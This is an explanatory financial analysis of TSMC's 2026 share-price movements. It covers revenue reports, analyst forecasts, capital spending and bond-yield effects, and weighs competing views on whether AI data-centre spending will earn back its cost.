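In a simplified example with invented numbers, a share will pay out NT$100 next year, the payout grows by 5% a year, and investors require a 9% return. The share is worth 100 ÷ (0.09 − 0.05), or NT$2,500. If higher bond yields raise the required return to 9.1%, the value falls by 2.4% to NT$2,439, which outweighs the gain from a permanent 1% increase in profit. A chipmaker can therefore lose more value from an inflation report that pushes up bond yields than it gains from a month of record revenue.

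Investors may also have priced in some of the good news already. TSMC's ADR gained 2.06% on 4 September and 2.35% on 8 September, according to 自由時報's *美股收盤》三大指數收黑僅費半獨強 台積電ADR上漲2.35％* (2026). On 7 September, TSMC led the Taiex to its second-highest close ever. Kerry Huang, an analyst at Concord Securities, told Focus Taiwan that investors had rushed to buy chip stocks after gains in the United States. He didn't mention the coming revenue report, so it's a guess that anyone was buying in anticipation of it.

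### What analysts expected

LSEG's consensus forecast for TSMC's third-quarter revenue was NT$1.46 trillion, just below the top of the company's own range. After July, TSMC needed to average NT$496 billion a month in August and September to reach that forecast. August revenue was 3.7% above that average.

After the August report, the same NT$1.46 trillion forecast implied only NT$478 billion for September, 7% less than in August. That was rather pessimistic, since revenue had fallen just 1.4% between those two months in 2025. Anyone who still held the forecast had probably not updated it. An average of analysts' forecasts can lag in this way, and investors who subtracted the revenue already reported would have expected more than the consensus. TSMC beat the consensus by 2.3%.

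Analysts were more optimistic about the share price than the market was that week. *台股重挫755點！台積電跌到2410元能買嗎？* (唐, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs target of NT$3,100, which was 29% above the closing price on 11 September. *TSMC Reports Record August Revenue Driven By Strong Global Demand* (Raghunath, 2026) gives a price target of US$552 for the ADR, 27% above its price the day before the report. Price targets are usually set for about a year ahead, so a two-day fall is weak evidence of whether they were right.

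### The July sell-off

TSMC's shares had fallen 4% two months earlier, on 16 July, when the company reported record second-quarter results, with revenue up 36% and net income up 77%. TNW's *TSMC posted record $40 billion revenue. Its stock fell 4%* attributes the fall to the company's spending plans. TSMC had raised its planned 2026 capital spending on factories and equipment from US$52–56 billion to US$60–64 billion and announced a further US$100 billion of investment in Arizona.

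The record revenue could hardly have surprised investors on 16 July, because the monthly reports had already shown it. The profit, the guidance and the spending plans were new. The August report contained only revenue, so it gave investors no comparable reason to sell.

Higher capital expenditure can lower a share price because TSMC pays for a factory before earning anything from it, and the future sales are uncertain. If demand for AI chips fell in 2028, the company would still bear the cost of equipment it ordered in 2026. The Arizona plan adds to this concern, since overseas factories are more expensive to run. The plan's US$100 billion total is also larger than the company's capital expenditure for 2026, so TSMC will presumably spread the spending over many years.

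But the increase looks less dramatic beside the company's sales forecast, which it raised on the same day:

- Before July: US$54 billion at the midpoint, against forecast revenue of at least US$159 billion, or about 34%
- After July: US$62 billion at the midpoint, against forecast revenue of at least US$171 billion, or about 36%

Planned spending rose by 15%, about twice as fast as the sales forecast, but its share of expected sales rose by only about two percentage points. Investors who sold because of the spending must have doubted that the sales would last, or that TSMC would earn as much on the new factories as on the old ones.

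It's also unclear how much of the 4% fall was due to TSMC. By TNW's own figures, the chip index was almost 19% below its peak by then, and the market had also fallen the day before. TNW claims that TSMC dragged the Nasdaq 100 down by 1.4%, but TSMC's ADRs trade on the New York Stock Exchange and aren't part of that index, so any effect must have come through other companies' shares. Investors did have doubts about AI. On 24 July the Taiex lost more than 1,100 points, and dealers cited both oil prices and a possible AI bubble, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan shares tumble on crude price spike, AI bubble concerns* (2026).

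In October TSMC raised its sales forecast again but left its capital expenditure plan unchanged, so investors did not have to worry about a second increase in spending.

### Falls just before the October results

TSMC published September's revenue on 8 October and its third-quarter accounts on 15 October. Its ADR fell in the last New York session before each release, by 2.1% on 7 October and 3.4% on 14 October, so investors were not reacting to the published figures.

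The first fall, to US$472.20, came as the yield on ten-year US government bonds reached 5.35%, the highest since April 2002. *美債殖利率走高 美股主指全收跌道瓊跌341點、台積電ADR挫逾2％* (張, 2026) reports that investors feared higher borrowing costs would limit the construction of AI data centres. The second, to US$430, followed news that US inflation was 3.7%, slightly above the 3.6% economists had forecast. *美通膨高於預期掀升息疑慮！美股費半跌4.3％、台積電ADR跌3.4％* (張, 2026) reports that investors were also worried that technology companies were borrowing too much to pay for AI.

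The chip index fell in all six sessions from 7 to 14 October, losing 11.6% in total. TSMC's ADR lost 10.8% over the same period, even though the September revenue report, published before the last five sessions, had shown quarterly revenue above the company's guidance.

On 14 October, TSMC's ADR was 1.2% below its price on 9 September, just before the August report, even though the company had since reported its highest monthly revenue to date and then its second-highest. The ADR had closed at about US$486 on 5 October.

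### What the sales say about AI spending

Investors disagreed more about what TSMC's sales mean for the AI boom than about the sales themselves. One view is that the sales are early, hard evidence that AI spending is still growing quickly. Raghunath, on the blog of the investment-data firm TIKR, took the fourth straight monthly rise as confirmation that "AI chip demand isn't slowing down anytime soon". 董 (2026), in *台积电8月营收5148亿元台币创新高，扩厂速度空前仍追不上需求*, pointed out that monthly and yearly growth had both picked up, and saw no sign of a seasonal slowdown.

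Duprey (2026), in *Taiwan Semiconductor September Revenue Surges 53% and Can't Keep Up With Demand*, went further and said the numbers had blown past the company's own guidance. That was premature, because the guidance covered a whole quarter and September's revenue was still to come. The headline also gives August's growth as September's. He noticed that the ADR had dipped before the New York market opened.

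TSMC's factory construction offers better evidence than the growth rates. Cliff Hou, TSMC's deputy co-chief operating officer, said in September that the company was building or equipping about 20 factories at once, compared with the usual four or five in earlier periods of rapid expansion. Its need for chipmaking equipment had nearly doubled since late 2025, and it still couldn't meet demand. The number of factories is a crude measure because they differ in size, but a company wouldn't start 20 because of one good month. The construction shows that TSMC is investing heavily in the expectation that the boom will continue, though that expectation could be wrong.

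In July, TNW argued that TSMC's revenue will keep setting records for as long as AI spending continues, so the records can't show whether that spending will pay off. This sceptical argument applies equally to August. TNW warned that demand for the finished data centres might arrive "later, smaller, or not at all", and added that the Bank for International Settlements, the investment firm Man Group and Goldman Sachs had given similar warnings. Goldman also has a high target for TSMC's shares, which is compatible with its warning because a supplier can profit for years from spending that its customers later regret.

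TSMC's revenue does not show whether the data centres that use its chips will earn back their cost. Suppose a cloud company borrows US$10 billion to build a data centre whose equipment lasts five years. To repay the loan over that time, the data centre has to earn about US$2.37 billion a year after running costs at an interest rate of 6%, or about US$2.50 billion at 8%. TSMC receives its part of the US$10 billion within weeks of delivering the chips, and that amount is the same whether the data centre goes on to earn US$3 billion a year or US$1 billion.

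The first view has held up well as a forecast of TSMC's sales, which reached a new record in October. The claim that growth was accelerating had weaker support in September, because much of the apparent acceleration came from the exchange rate. The exchange rate contributed less to October's faster growth, which is much better evidence of acceleration.

Investors can check this first view against the spending plans of cloud companies, which buy many of the accelerators. TSMC's orders reflect those plans indirectly, and in October Wei said customers kept raising their requests. But higher budgets wouldn't answer the sceptics, who accept that the spending is large, because a company can raise its budget long before it has earned anything from the last one. Answering them would require comparing the revenue that AI developers and cloud companies earn from AI users with the full cost of the computing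 behind it.

TNW's evidence on that point is thin. It notes that the industry has spent nearly US$1.6 trillion on AI over a decade without proportionate returns. If much of that spending is recent, the data centres have had little time to earn the money back, and returns would be low so far whether the investment was good or bad.

The sceptics have a stronger case when they warn against reading much into a single month. TSMC's revenue fell by 20.8% in February 2026, which on its own might have looked like the end of the boom, but revenue for that quarter grew by about 41% in US dollars. August's revenue fits the later trend, but investors could not have known that from the August figure alone.

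Share prices suggest that investors took the question of repayment seriously. On 14 October, when they were worried about AI companies' debts, TSMC's shares fell 3.4%, Oracle's fell 8.9%, and those of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, fell 15.5%. The much larger falls at the two AI infrastructure companies are at least consistent with the data-centre example. TSMC is exposed to the same problem, but less directly. If lenders became unwilling to finance new data centres, orders for chips would fall first, and TSMC's revenue would fall months later.
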